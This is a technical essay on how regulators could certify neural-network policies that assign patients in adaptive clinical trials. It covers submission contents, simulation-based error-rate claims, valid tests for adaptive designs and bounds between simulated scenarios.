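Matsuura, Honda and colleagues (2021) trained networks for a trial to find the right dose of a drug (*Optimal adaptive allocation using deep reinforcement learning in a dose‐response study*). The trial has 150 patients and five doses, from 0 mg (placebo) to 8 mg. The first 50 patients are split equally between the doses. After that, the network receives the results so far and returns a probability for each dose, and the investigators use these probabilities to assign the next ten patients at random.

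The network takes 14 numbers as input: each dose's average advantage over placebo, the spread of responses at each dose, and the share of patients assigned to each. It learned from a million trials simulated with a world model that has three equally likely curves for how the effect grows with the dose.

Matsuura and colleagues trained four networks, rewarding each for a property that a trial team would care about instead of for information gain. One was rewarded for detecting an effect, one for identifying the right type of curve, one for estimating the target dose accurately, and one for keeping the error in the estimated curve small.

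Each network improved the property it was trained on, compared with giving every dose 30 patients. The network trained to minimise the error in the estimated curve also did better on most other measures, although it had less power to detect an effect. Its advantage came from adapting, because a fixed design with the same average number of patients at each dose did not perform as well. The gains from all the networks depended on the shape of the true curve, and the network trained on curve error did poorly when the effect rose exponentially with dose, a shape it had not seen in training.

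The network trained for power can be checked against a known best design. Under the training curves, the best way to detect an effect is to put half the patients on placebo and half on the highest dose. The network favoured those two doses but didn't fully reach that split, which Matsuura and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. A policy can therefore be better than the usual design and still do worse than a simple rule that a statistician could write down.

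To control false positives, they simulated 10,000 trials of a drug with no effect and made the final test stricter until about 2.5% of the trials gave a false positive. The required significance level ranged from 0.024 for the network that identified the curve to 0.0165 for the one that minimised error. They note that no theorem guarantees the result.

Matsuura and colleagues used only one no-effect scenario. It is enough to cover any mean placebo response, because the network and the test use only differences from placebo, so adding the same amount to every response changes nothing. But the scenario fixes the variance of the responses at 4.5. If the real variance were 9, chance differences between doses would be larger, the network would assign patients differently, and a significance level of 0.0165 might no longer be strict enough. A certificate would therefore have to cover a range of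 variances.

Matsuura and colleagues later trained a policy for phase I cancer trials, which Yuan's dose-finding network was also built for. Yuan points out that Matsuura's network both assigned the doses and recommended the final one, which makes it harder to tell where an error came from. Yuan's design avoids this by leaving the final choice to a written rule.

In Yuan's trials, which have no test for a false positive, the corresponding errors are recommending too high a dose and stopping when a safe dose exists. The networks trained to avoid toxicity recommended too high a dose in 16–17% of trials, compared with 21–23% for the conventional designs. But they stopped by mistake in 2.1–3.5% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the conventional ones.

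This caution comes from the reward. A correct final choice adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each serious toxic reaction subtracts 0.05. The 2-point difference between a right and a wrong choice therefore equals the penalty for 40 toxic reactions. When Yuan removed the penalty, the networks chose the right dose in about 60% of trials, as often as the conventional designs, but caused 9.1 to 9.8 toxic reactions per trial instead of 6.5 to 7.0. Reviewers would need to see the penalty because setting it is a medical judgement.

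Both groups report only simulated trials, and there appears to be no published account of a real trial in which a network like theirs chose the doses.

### What the sponsor would submit

Matsuura and colleagues suggest that a trial protocol should state the policy's inputs, actions and reward, along with examples of how it assigns patients. A regulator who wanted to reproduce the evidence would need more. For their error-minimising network, the submission might contain the following:

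| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Weights | About 71,000 numbers that turn the 14 inputs into five probabilities |
| Code | The programs that train the network, run it and simulate trials, with software versions |
| Random seeds | Separate seeds for training and for the test simulations, and a procedure for generating the real assignments |
| World model | Three equally likely dose-response curves, a maximum effect of 1.65, and normally distributed noise with variance 4.5 |
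| Training record | One million simulated trials, an update after every 1,000, the reward, and any other networks trained |
| Permitted actions | Equal allocation for the first 50 patients, then any of the five doses for each patient |
| Final analysis | A test of the candidate curves at a significance level of 0.0165, followed by the rule for choosing and fitting a curve |

The sponsor has to submit the network's weights, because the same training method can produce different networks. In one of Yuan's settings, trials run with five networks that differed only in their training seed averaged 6.97 toxic reactions, with a standard deviation of 1.22 between networks. A network one standard deviation above that average would result in 8.2 per trial, about as many as the conventional designs. Some methods produce more consistent networks. The 16 networks that Foster and colleagues trained for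 the location task had an average score of 10.91 nats, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

Code and a method's name also don't specify enough. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that a method's specification should include the network's architecture, the accuracy of the training score and the computing budget, because these can matter more than the choice of method.

The training record should include the networks that the developer rejected. Suppose a developer trains ten networks, each with a true false-positive rate of 2.6%, and tests each in 10,000 simulated trials. The estimates will vary by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 2.35%. If the developer submits only the network with that estimate, the network will appear to meet a 2.5% limit that it actually exceeds. Testing the chosen network again in new simulations with new seeds removes this bias. Yuan separates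 the seeds for training, validation and testing for a similar reason.

In the real trial, unlike in the simulations, the sponsor would have to keep the random seed from the investigators until the trial is over, so that they can't predict the next patient's assignment.

Reviewers can see from the world model what the network has had a chance to learn. Kriz and colleagues trained one language model on a list containing only mammals, then asked it to identify animals of all kinds. It did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals. During training, "Is it a mammal?" was useless to ask because the answer was always yes. A reviewer with the list could have predicted this.

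Limits on the permitted actions can be coded outside the network, where reviewers can read them. Yuan's program blocks any move above the highest dose, and the network can move only one dose level at a time. These limits hold whatever the network's weights are. It is better to impose them before training, because a pre-trained policy often performs poorly when strict constraints are added later (*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, 2026).

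The submission needs to describe the final analysis in as much detail as the network. When Yuan revised the rule for picking the final dose, the share of trials that selected the right dose rose by about ten percentage points, mostly because of a change in how the rule breaks ties. The penalised networks and the conventional designs differed by only two to four points. A certificate for the network would therefore mean little unless it also required a fixed analysis, including the tie-breaking rule.

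## Deciding what simulation has to prove

A developer who has trained a policy already has one simulated result, the training score. Regulators couldn't accept that score as the certificate, because it is an average over the prior and they want to know the worst-case performance.

Suppose the prior for the 100-patient trial gives a 5% chance that both treatments work in fewer than 10% of patients. In those cases the policy produces a false positive 30% of the time, and in all other cases 1% of the time. Averaged over the prior, the false positive rate is 2.45%, just inside the 2.5% limit. But a real trial has only one true response rate for each treatment. If both rates are 8%, the trial has a 30% chance of declaring one treatment better when the two are equal.

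Training does little to improve the policy in a rare case like this. An extra nat of information there adds only 0.05 nats to the average score, while an extra 0.1 nats everywhere else adds 0.095. With limited training time, the network will mostly improve on the common cases.

A policy can also score high by learning the wrong thing. Suppose earlier trials have already measured the control's response rate in 1,000 patients, and the world model includes those results. A policy trained to gain information has little left to learn from the control arm, so it gives that arm the fewest patients it can, say 10 out of 100. If the final test ignores the earlier trials, as regulators usually expect, it compares 90 patients with 10. When the response rates are 35% and 65%, the test's power falls from about 88% under equal allocation to 47%.

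Averages are still useful for measuring performance. Baas and colleagues compute policies that maximise power averaged over the possible response rates, but they limit false positives at individual response rates as well as on average.

Deep adaptive design also leaves out the decision that regulators care about most, which is whether to declare that a treatment works. Its network only chooses measurements, so someone has to add a test. The certificate has to name that test because the false-positive rate depends on both the policy and the test. The Neyman policy's false-positive rate reached 82% with a textbook test but stays below 5% with a test built for that policy.

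### A table of claims

Suppose a developer wants to certify a network that can change the allocation in the 100-patient trial and stop the trial early. The certificate might contain six claims. Apart from the 2.5% limit, the pass marks here are illustrations, and the sponsor would have to agree on the actual ones with the regulator.

| Claim | Scenarios | Pass mark | Comparison design |
|---|---|---|---|
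| False positives | Treatments equally effective, at any response rate from 20% to 50% | At most 2.5% at the worst rate | Equal allocation, as a check on the simulator |
| Power | New treatment better by 30 points, control rate from 20% to 50% | At least 80% at the worst rate | Group sequential trial with equal allocation |
| Interval coverage | Differences from 0 to 30 points | 95% intervals contain the true difference at least 95% of the time | Group sequential trial with adjusted intervals |
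| Bias | Differences from 0 to 30 points | Average estimate within 1 point of the truth | Group sequential trial with adjusted estimates |
| Harmful or costly designs | New treatment better or worse by 10 to 30 points | On average, at most half the patients on the worse arm; more than 60 patients there in at most 5% of trials | Equal allocation |
| Sample size | Differences of 0, 15 and 30 points; slow and fast enrolment | At most 80 patients on average and never more than 100 | Group sequential trial |

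The comparison design matters because a network that can stop early will usually need fewer patients than a trial that can't, even if the network's allocations are useless. Comparing the network with a group sequential trial, which can also stop early, shows what the network adds. Robertson and colleagues similarly suggest that group sequential designs are a more interesting comparison for adaptive allocation than the usual one, equal allocation alone.

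In a trial with several treatments, the power claim must also define success, which could mean finding at least one effective treatment, finding all of them, or picking the best. Robertson and colleagues warn that a policy can have high power by one definition and low power by another.

They also give a formula for bias in trials with yes/no outcomes and no early stopping. If *N* is the number of patients on an arm and *p̂* is the share who respond,

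bias = −Cov(*N*, *p̂*) / E(*N*).

If an arm gets more patients when it looks good, its sample size and estimated response rate have positive covariance, and the estimate is too low on average. For example, a policy might abandon a treatment if the first two patients don't respond, and otherwise give it to 48 more. If the true response rate is 20%, the estimate is zero in 64% of trials and averages 21.4% in the rest. The overall average is 7.7%, about 12 points too low. ICH generally expects little or no bias in a trial's main estimate, so this policy would need a corrected estimate or a different allocation rule.

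Robertson and colleagues observe that researchers report benefits to patients in the trial less often than error rates, although those benefits are a common reason to adapt a trial. The harm claim covers patients in the trial. It might also need to include a minimum number of patients on each arm, because ICH warns that a policy that optimizes for efficacy can assign too few patients to a treatment that is slightly less effective but safer overall.

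### Calculating the error rate or proving a limit

The false-positive limit is the hardest of the six claims to establish by simulation, because it has to hold at every value of the nuisance parameters. A sponsor can sometimes avoid simulating it.

If the outcomes are yes or no and the network sees only the running tallies, the method of Baas and colleagues gives the exact answer. For a trial of a control *C* and a new treatment *D*, the probability of finishing with a particular tally is

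P(tally) = *g* × *p*<sub>C</sub><sup>*s*<sub>C</sub></sup>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)<sup>*f*<sub>C</sub></sup> × *p*<sub>D</sub><sup>*s*<sub>D</sub></sup>(1 − *p*<sub>D</sub>)<sup>*f*<sub>D</sub></sup>,

where *p* is an arm's response rate, and *s* and *f* are its numbers of responders and non-responders. The policy affects only *g*, which adds up its assignment probabilities along every route to that tally. Since *g* doesn't depend on the response rates, a computer can calculate it once and then find the false-positive rate for any response rate the arms might share.

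Baas and colleagues use this to build two kinds of test. An *unconditional exact test* has a single threshold, strict enough for the worst shared response rate. A *conditional exact test* has a separate threshold for each total number of responders. If the treatments are equally effective, the probabilities of all tallies with the same total contain the same powers of the shared response rate, so the rate cancels out and the thresholds can be set without knowing it.

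A strict test need not reduce power much if the designers plan the policy around it. Baas and colleagues' best combination paired an unconditional exact test with a policy that limits false positives and protects allocation to the better arm. It had substantially more power than equal allocation and sent more patients to the better treatment. Developers of a learned policy could similarly include the final test in the training simulations.

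The exact calculation may be impractical with more arms, continuous outcomes or a network that reads the whole history. The sponsor can then look for an analysis that limits false positives whatever the policy does.

ICH favors such methods for a different reason. It generally recommends analyses that stay valid if the monitoring committee departs from the planned rule. Suppose the rule is to continue with the more effective of two doses, but at the interim analysis both work about equally well and the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. The committee should be free to choose the lower dose. If the final test is valid only when everyone follows the rule, the protocol has to stress that requirement.

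An analysis that still works when a committee overrules the network also works when nobody understands why the network made its choice, which is a big advantage for a learned policy.

### Combination tests

A combination test divides the trial into stages and calculates a separate p-value for each, using only the patients who enrolled in that stage. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the new treatment as the one observed, if there is no effect. The network can use all the data so far to choose the next stage's size and allocation, but it can't change them during the stage.

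Suppose the p-values are 0.10 for the first stage and 0.03 for the second. On the normal scale these are *z* = 1.28 and *z* = 1.88. If both stages have equal weight, the combined result is

*z* = (1.28 + 1.88) / √2 = 2.24,

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.013, below the 0.025 threshold.

This works because each stage uses new patients. If the treatments are equally effective, the second-stage *z* has a standard normal distribution regardless of the first-stage results and the network's response to them. The two stages' *z* values are therefore independent, and their sum divided by √2 is also standard normal. As a result, no second-stage allocation can raise the false-positive rate.

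The sponsor has to fix the weights in advance. If it could give all the weight to whichever stage had the better result, it would get two chances at a 2.5% test, and the false-positive rate would be 4.9%.

The two-to-one trial described earlier ended with 38 of 58 patients responding on the new treatment and 17 of 42 on the control. The textbook test gave a *z* of about 2.55. Analyzing the stages separately gives 1.44 and 1.98, which combine to 2.42, so the evidence is slightly weaker but still sufficient.

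The loss of power grows when the network changes the stage sizes a lot. Suppose the sponsor plans two stages of 50 patients with equal weights, and the network enlarges the second to 150. Each second-stage patient then counts for less than a first-stage patient, so the combined test of 200 patients has about the same power as an ordinary fixed-size trial of 187.

A bigger limitation is that the network can adapt only between stages. ICH mentions this approach for adaptive randomisation, with changes at one or a few interim analyses. It would suit a network that acts two or three times, but a policy that chooses each of 30 measurements based on the previous results would lose most of its chances to adapt.

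*Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* gives a test that controls the familywise error rate for policies that adapt after every patient. The test repeatedly reweights the usual test statistic during the trial, and its guarantee holds for normally distributed outcomes and a large class of allocation rules. It loses much power when allocation probabilities are extreme, but it had at least as much power as the usual test for published Bayesian allocation schemes. *Familywise error rate control for block response-adaptive randomization* takes the same approach for policies that adapt after each block of patients.

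Combination tests also need a valid test within each stage, and the usual large-sample tests may not be valid when a stage is small. With ten patients and yes/no outcomes, the sponsor would want an exact test.

### Likelihood ratios that work for any design

When a network adapts after every patient, the analyst can instead test for an effect with a running likelihood ratio. Before each outcome, the analyst specifies its probability under the null hypothesis, *p*<sub>0</sub>, and under some alternative, *q*. The ratio starts at 1. After each outcome *y* from design *d*, the analyst multiplies the ratio by *q*(*y* | *d*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *d*), and declares an effect if it ever reaches 40.

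For example, suppose 20% of patients with a disease are known to recover without treatment. A trial tests a low dose and a high dose, and the alternative hypothesis is that 35% recover on the low dose and 50% on the high one. A recovery on the high dose multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the drug does nothing, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. On the low dose the multipliers are 1.75 and 0.8125, and the average is again 1. The network can therefore switch between doses in any way without changing the ratio's expected value.

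The general proof is short. Under the null hypothesis, the expected multiplier for any design *d* is

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *d*) × *q*(*y* | *d*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *d*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *q*(*y* | *d*) = 1,

because the probabilities of all outcomes under the alternative add up to 1. The expected value of the ratio after the next outcome therefore equals its current value. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

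If we freeze the ratio the first time it reaches 40, or at the end of the trial if it never does, its expected value is still 1. If it reaches 40 with probability *P*, those trials contribute at least 40*P* to the expected value, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So 40*P* ≤ 1, and *P* is at most 0.025.

The proof requires only that the network choose the design, and the analyst choose *q*, before the outcome is observed. The network can be deterministic, stop the trial at any time, or keep training during the experiment, as Step-DAD does. A certificate's other claims would still require a frozen policy.

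The world model's predictions can serve as *q*. If they are poor, the ratio grows slowly and the trial loses power, but the false-positive limit still holds.

The null hypothesis in the 100-patient trial is that the two treatments share a response rate, which could have any value. The analyst can calculate the ratio's denominator using the shared rate that makes the observed results most probable. That rate gives the largest possible denominator, so the ratio can never exceed the one calculated with the true rate. The 2.5% limit therefore holds at every shared response rate, and the analyst doesn't need to simulate a grid of rates.

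This protection requires more patients. In the example with 38 of 58 and 17 of 42 responders, even choosing the best-fitting pair of response rates with hindsight gives a likelihood ratio of only 22, short of the 40 needed to declare an effect. The textbook test and the combination test both find an effect in the same data. If patients kept responding at the same rates, even the hindsight ratio would not reach 40 until about 119 patients had enrolled.

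The maximum sample size rises substantially even in favourable conditions. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with known variance, there is no nuisance parameter and the alternative is exactly right. A trial that needs 100 patients for 80% power with an ordinary test would have to allow for just under 140, although it would stop after fewer than 90 on average.

Many related methods go by the name *anytime-valid inference*. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, describe them as valid for every adaptive design but often low in power, because they guard against all possible designs instead of just the one the experimenters used.

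The methods also need assumptions about the outcomes. The likelihood ratio uses the probability of each outcome under the null hypothesis, which is simple to calculate for independent yes/no responses but may not be for blood pressure or survival. According to Cho and colleagues, the versions whose guarantees hold exactly at any sample size need known limits on how extreme outcomes can be. Some newer versions relax this requirement, but their guarantees are approximate.

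### Re-randomisation tests

Another approach relies on the policy's own random choices. Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, start from the idea that if the treatment has no effect, a patient's outcome would have been the same on either arm. The analyst can therefore keep the recorded outcomes in their original order and rerun only the assignments:

1. Calculate the difference between the arms in the real trial.
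2. Run the policy again on the same sequence of patients. It draws new random assignments, but each patient keeps their recorded outcome.
3. Calculate the difference between the new groups.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If 1% of the reruns produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.01. Robertson and colleagues cite work showing that 15,000 reruns are enough to estimate even very small p-values accurately.

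Simon and Simon prove that this method limits false positives at any sample size, for any test statistic and for any rule that fixes its assignment probabilities in advance as a function of the history. A neural network qualifies if it draws each assignment at random. They tested the method at the 5% level in simulated trials of 50 patients that adapted after the first ten. The false-positive rate was 4.9%, and 5.0% when patients' outcomes improved steadily during the trial, which can make ordinary tests badly misleading.

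The proof requires that, given the earlier patients' characteristics and outcomes, the next patient's characteristics and outcome do not depend on which treatments the earlier patients received. Doctors could violate this condition by guessing which arm the policy currently favours and changing whom they enrol. When Simon and Simon made each patient's outcome depend directly on the current assignment probability, the false-positive rate rose to 6.4%.

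The null hypothesis is also stricter than it may appear, because it requires that the treatment not change the distribution of outcomes at all. A drug that made blood pressure more variable without changing its average could therefore produce a significant result.

The loss of power can be large. Simon and Simon chose treatment effects that a trial with equal randomisation would detect 90% of the time. Adaptive randomisation with their test detected them 76% of the time with 50 patients and 85% with 100. Capping each arm's chance of receiving the next patient at 67% raised power to 82% with 50 patients and left it at 85% with 100.

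This test doesn't work for most deep adaptive design networks, because they return the same design whenever they are given the same history. Every rerun reproduces the real trial exactly, so there is nothing to compare it with. A little randomness doesn't help much. If the network assigns the first five patients by fair coin toss and the rest deterministically, only 32 sequences of assignments are possible. The p-value then can't be lower than 1/32, or 3.1%, so the trial can never pass a test at 2.5%.

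ICH discourages predictable, deterministic allocation, so a network for a confirmatory trial should return assignment probabilities, as Matsuura's does. Predictability may not matter for a laboratory instrument choosing where to measure next, and a likelihood ratio would suit a deterministic network better there.

Re-randomisation also makes the other claims slower to simulate, because every simulated trial needs its own reruns. Simon and Simon used 500 reruns for each of 5,000 trials, or 2.5 million in total. With a network that takes ten milliseconds per decision and makes 40 decisions per trial, that many reruns would take about 12 days on one processor for each scenario.

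### Simulating the trial again afterwards

The method of Cho and colleagues requires less caution than the likelihood ratio and works for deterministic policies. It uses simulation after the experiment, when the analyst has data on the nuisance parameters.

To test whether an arm's average outcome equals a particular value, the analyst sets the arm's average to that value in a simulator. The other arms' averages and every arm's variability come from the real data. The analyst runs the policy many times in the simulator and rejects the value if the arm's average in the real data falls in the most extreme 5% of the simulated averages. The values that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval.

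Simply using the estimated averages of the other arms doesn't work. Cho and colleagues show this with a trial that splits the first half of its patients equally between two arms and assigns the rest to the arm that is ahead. When the arms are equally good, chance decides which arm gets the second half, but in the simulator a small error in the other arm's estimated average changes how often that arm wins. A larger trial doesn't fix this, because it makes the error smaller but also makes the policy more sensitive to small differences.

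The proposed solution, "simulation with optimism", deliberately sets the estimates for the other arms slightly too high. In this example, the arm under test then wins less often in the simulator and gets fewer patients. Its simulated averages spread further above the hypothesised value, so a high result in the real trial looks less surprising.

In tests on synthetic data and a political science survey, the confidence intervals were up to 50% narrower than those from existing methods and still contained the true value as often as they should. The improvement was greatest for arms the policy had rarely chosen.

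The guarantee is weaker than for the other methods because it holds only as the experiment becomes very large. It also requires that every arm would keep receiving patients indefinitely if the experiment continued. A policy that permanently abandons an arm after two failures breaks this condition. Cho and colleagues prove error control for a range of common adaptive designs, and a sponsor would need to argue that a particular network behaves like one of them. The analyst must also know the exact policy the experimenters used, so a committee that overruled the network for reasons outside the specified policy would undermine the analysis.

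For a confirmatory trial, this makes the method a poor replacement for a test that is valid at the actual sample size. It could be more useful for estimating the effects of arms the trial didn't focus on, or in laboratory experiments with thousands of cheap measurements.

### Which claims are left for simulation

If the sponsor uses an exact test, a combination test, a likelihood ratio or a re-randomisation test, and its assumptions hold, the false-positive limit does not depend on which scenarios are simulated. Simulating a few no-effect scenarios is still useful for checking the software. If the simulated false-positive rate is 4% when the proven limit is 2.5%, the code probably has a mistake, or the simulator violates one of the proof's assumptions.

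The same proof can often establish interval coverage. If a test is valid for every possible effect size, the sizes it doesn't reject form an interval with the right coverage. This is simplest when the treatment shifts every outcome by the same amount, because the analyst can subtract a proposed effect from the treated patients' outcomes and test whether any difference remains. For yes/no outcomes the calculation is harder, and the sponsor may still need to check coverage by simulation.

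Bias usually has to be measured by simulation, although corrected estimates can reduce it. One correction gives more weight to patients whose assignment was unlikely, but it doesn't work with a deterministic network because the other arm always has zero probability of being assigned.

Simulation also has to establish power, the number of patients on the worse arm, and the sample size. A valid test doesn't guarantee any of these. A network that sent every patient to the new treatment could never produce a false positive in a comparison with the control, but it could never detect an effect either.

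These simulations could also show that the network isn't worth using. In Simon and Simon's 50-patient trials, a developer would have to justify a fall in power from 90% to 76%, perhaps by showing that many more patients received the better treatment.

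## How many simulations are enough, and what happens between the simulated points

Even with a perfect simulator, a simulated false-positive rate can be too low for three reasons. The sponsor may have simulated too few trials, so the estimate is low by chance. The developer may have tested many networks and submitted the one with the lowest simulated rate. Or the true response rate may lie between the values the sponsor simulated, where the false-positive rate is higher.

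If the final test is valid for any policy, these problems affect only the other claims, such as power and harm.

### How precise a simulated rate is

Each simulated trial of an ineffective drug either produces a false positive or doesn't. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate from *N* independent trials has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

With a true rate of 2.5% and 100,000 simulated trials, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.025 × 0.975 / 100,000), or 0.049 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, a margin of 0.1 points either way. The FDA considers that precise enough in most cases. With 10,000 trials the margin is 0.3 points, so an estimate of 2.4% could easily come from a design with a true rate of 2.6%.

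The agency may still accept 10,000 trials per scenario if the grid of scenarios is particularly fine and every estimate is below the limit. It also generally accepts fewer trials if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. This second condition is safer because a less precise estimate must be further below the limit to pass. With a one-sided 95% bound, a design passes with at most 224 false positives in 10,000 trials (2.24%) or 2,418 in 100,000 (2.42%).

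To have a 90% chance of passing, the design needs a true type I error rate of about 2.06% with 10,000 simulated trials, or 2.36% with 100,000. The sponsor can lower the rate by making the final test stricter, but will then need more patients to keep the same power. For an ordinary test with 80% power, that means about 6% more patients with 10,000 simulated trials and 2% more with 100,000. Simulated patients are much cheaper than real ones, so the sponsor has a good reason to run more simulations.

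### Harm that never shows up

Some of a policy's errors should be so rare that the simulations never show one. A dose-finding network might, for instance, raise the dose straight after a serious toxic reaction. If this happens in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no case in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*.

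If an error doesn't occur in 10,000 trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 3 trials in 10,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs three million trials without the error.

If one case turns up, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*N*. If the developer then retrains the network until the case disappears, the retrained network has to be tested on new simulated patients. A clean result on the original patients would mean little, because the developer changed the network to pass on exactly those patients.

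The rule also applies only to the simulated scenario. A network that never overdoses patients when 20% of them have a toxic reaction may overdose them when 40% do, so the developer should run most of the simulations on scenarios where harm is most likely. A coded limit, like the maximum dose in Yuan's program, protects against some errors better than any number of simulations.

### Picking the luckiest network

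An earlier example showed how the best of ten networks can look better than it is. A single training run can produce many more than ten candidates, because developers usually save copies of the network as it trains and keep the one that scores best.

Suppose a developer has 200 saved versions, all with a true false-positive rate of 2.7%, and tests each in 10,000 independent trials. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.16 percentage points. The lowest of the 200 estimates is typically about 2.75 standard errors below the true rate, or about 2.25%. The version with that estimate appears to meet the 2.5% limit comfortably, although the true rates of all 200 exceed it.

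Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below 2.5% helps but doesn't solve the problem. A version with a true rate of 2.7% would pass that check about 0.2% of the time. With 200 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three.

The solution is to freeze the chosen version and test it in new trials. In 100,000 new trials its estimate will be close to 2.7%, and it has almost no chance of passing. The earlier results can still guide the choice, as long as the developer doesn't count them as evidence for the certificate.

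Iqbal and Rainforth followed this procedure in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) with a network for a two-stage drug trial. The drug may help all patients or only those with a certain biomarker. After the first stage, the network can stop the trial, continue with the biomarker group alone or continue with everyone, and it sets the size of the second stage. During training, they scored the network every 200 updates on the same 50,000 validation trials and kept the best version. Training could last 16,000 updates, so they chose from up to 80 versions. They then evaluated the final networks on a million test trials, where the networks achieved 99.7% of the expected value of the best possible policy, which could be calculated for this trial.

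The score in that study was the trial's financial value, not its error rate. Iqbal and Rainforth didn't have to simulate the error rate, because they used a combination test that limits false positives whatever the network does.

New trials remove the selection effect only if the developer uses them to test one network. If that network fails, the developer may test others. If each has a true rate of exactly 2.5%, each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is over half. The developer should therefore report how many networks it tested. It can also correct for them by dividing the 5% chance allowed for each test by the number of attempts. For 200 networks tested in 100,000 trials each, this lowers the highest estimate that passes from 2.42% to about 2.33%. The threshold is only slightly stricter, but testing all 200 networks takes 20 million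 trials.

Training or tuning a policy to have few false positives at the simulated response rates may also give it more of them at other rates. Sklar warns in the abstract of a talk, *rigorous validation with proof by simulation*, that optimised designs are "incentivized to give false positives in places that are not checked". Simulating new trials at the same response rates won't reveal those extra false positives.

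### Between the simulated points

Regulators currently judge case by case whether a grid of scenarios is fine enough. Yang and colleagues cite a progress report on an FDA programme for complex trial designs, in which regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies.

To save effort, the software described in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025) adjusts a trial's stopping thresholds until the false-positive rate is about 5% in a single main no-effect scenario. It finds them with few simulations by fitting a Gaussian process (a statistical curve) to the results so far. Such curves often interpolate well between simulated points, but their margins of error depend on assumptions about how smooth the true curve is. Yang and colleagues point out that these assumptions may be false or impossible to check.

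Yang and colleagues instead prove a bound on how much the false-positive rate can change between simulated points. Their method, *Continuous Simulation Extension*, relies on the fact that a small change in the true response rate changes the probability of each possible history only slightly.

Suppose both treatments in a trial of 100 patients work 30% of the time. If they worked 31% of the time instead, any particular history with 40 responders would be 1.57 times as probable, and any with 20 responders 0.61 times as probable. The network would make the same decisions for each history, because the true response rate isn't one of its inputs. The false-positive rate is the total probability of the histories that end in a declared effect, so it can change only as fast as those probabilities do.

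This is why the method suits policies that nobody can interpret. A network may switch abruptly from one arm to the other when a single patient responds, but its false-positive rate still varies smoothly with the true response rate. The proof relies on the random variation between patients. In a deterministic physical system, a tiny change in a parameter can change the result completely, so the method may not work.

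### The tilt-bound

Let *a* be the false-positive rate at a simulated point, and let *r* be the ratio of a data set's probability at a nearby point to its probability at the simulated one. The false-positive rate at the nearby point is the average of *r* over simulated trials, counting only those that end in a false positive. A standard result called Hölder's inequality then gives, for any number *q* greater than 1,

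rate at the nearby point ≤ *a*<sup>1−1/*q*</sup> × (average of *r*<sup>*q*</sup>)<sup>1/*q*</sup>.

Yang and colleagues call this the *tilt-bound*. The policy affects only *a*, which the simulation estimates. The second factor depends only on the model that generates the outcomes, so the analyst can calculate it without knowing anything about the policy.

For a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1, the bound becomes

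*a*<sup>1−1/*q*</sup> × exp((*q* − 1)*v*<sup>2</sup> / 2),

where *v* is the distance between the two points. The bound holds for every *q*, so the analyst can choose the one that gives the lowest limit. If the rate is 2.0% at the simulated point and the distance is 0.1, the best choice is *q* = 28. The first factor is then 0.0230 and the second is 1.144, so the false-positive rate at the nearby point is at most 2.6%.

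For comparison, an ordinary one-sided test with a rate of 2.0% at the first point has a rate of 2.5% at the second. By a classical theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is also the highest rate that any rule could reach there, however complicated. The tilt-bound is therefore only about 0.1 points higher than necessary:

| Distance from a point with a 2.0% rate | Tilt-bound | Highest rate any rule could reach |
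|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 6.0% |

Inequalities cruder than the tilt-bound give much looser limits. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true rate is 2.5% and the simulated point is 0.25 away. The tilt-bound gives a limit of 2.73%, while Pinsker's inequality, a well-known alternative, gives about 14%.

In a trial with many patients, one unit of distance is roughly one standard error of an estimate that uses all the data. With 100 patients and a response rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a distance of 0.1 is less than half a percentage point. Larger trials have smaller standard errors, so they need finer grids.

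We can now apply the tilt-bound to the FDA's cancer example, which simulates six mortality rates from 75% to 99%. Suppose the trial has 200 patients and the simulated false-positive rate is 2.0% at every point. Midway between 75% and 80%, the tilt-bound is about 15%. An ordinary test's false-positive rate would be far lower, and a reviewer who understands the test can say so. For a network that nobody can interpret, the tilt-bound can't rule out a rate that high. Simulating about 60 points, spaced more closely at the higher mortality rates, would lower the bound to 2.6% over the whole range. At 100,000 trials per point, that requires six million simulated trials instead of 600,000.

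### Checking a fixed design

The method has two versions. *Validation* checks a design whose final test is already fixed:

1. Divide the range of parameter values into small regions, called tiles.
2. Simulate the trial many times at the centre of each tile.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate at the centre.
4. Use the tilt-bound to extend this limit to the whole tile.

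With several unknown parameters, the tiles are small boxes. Yang and colleagues prove that, for the common models they consider, the tilt-bound is highest at one of each box's corners, so the computer only has to check those.

The result is a map of upper limits. Whatever the true parameter value is, the limit at that value is correct with, say, 95% confidence. This guarantee applies to each point separately, not to the whole map at once, but a real trial has only one true value.

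For the 100-patient trial, the certificate should cover shared response rates from 20% to 50%. With 322 simulated points evenly spaced on a suitable scale, every response rate in that range is within 0.01 units of a simulated one. To guarantee an error rate of at most 2.5% across the range, the error rate at each simulated point must be at most 2.43%. With 100,000 simulated trials per point, the estimated error rate has to be about 2.35% or lower.

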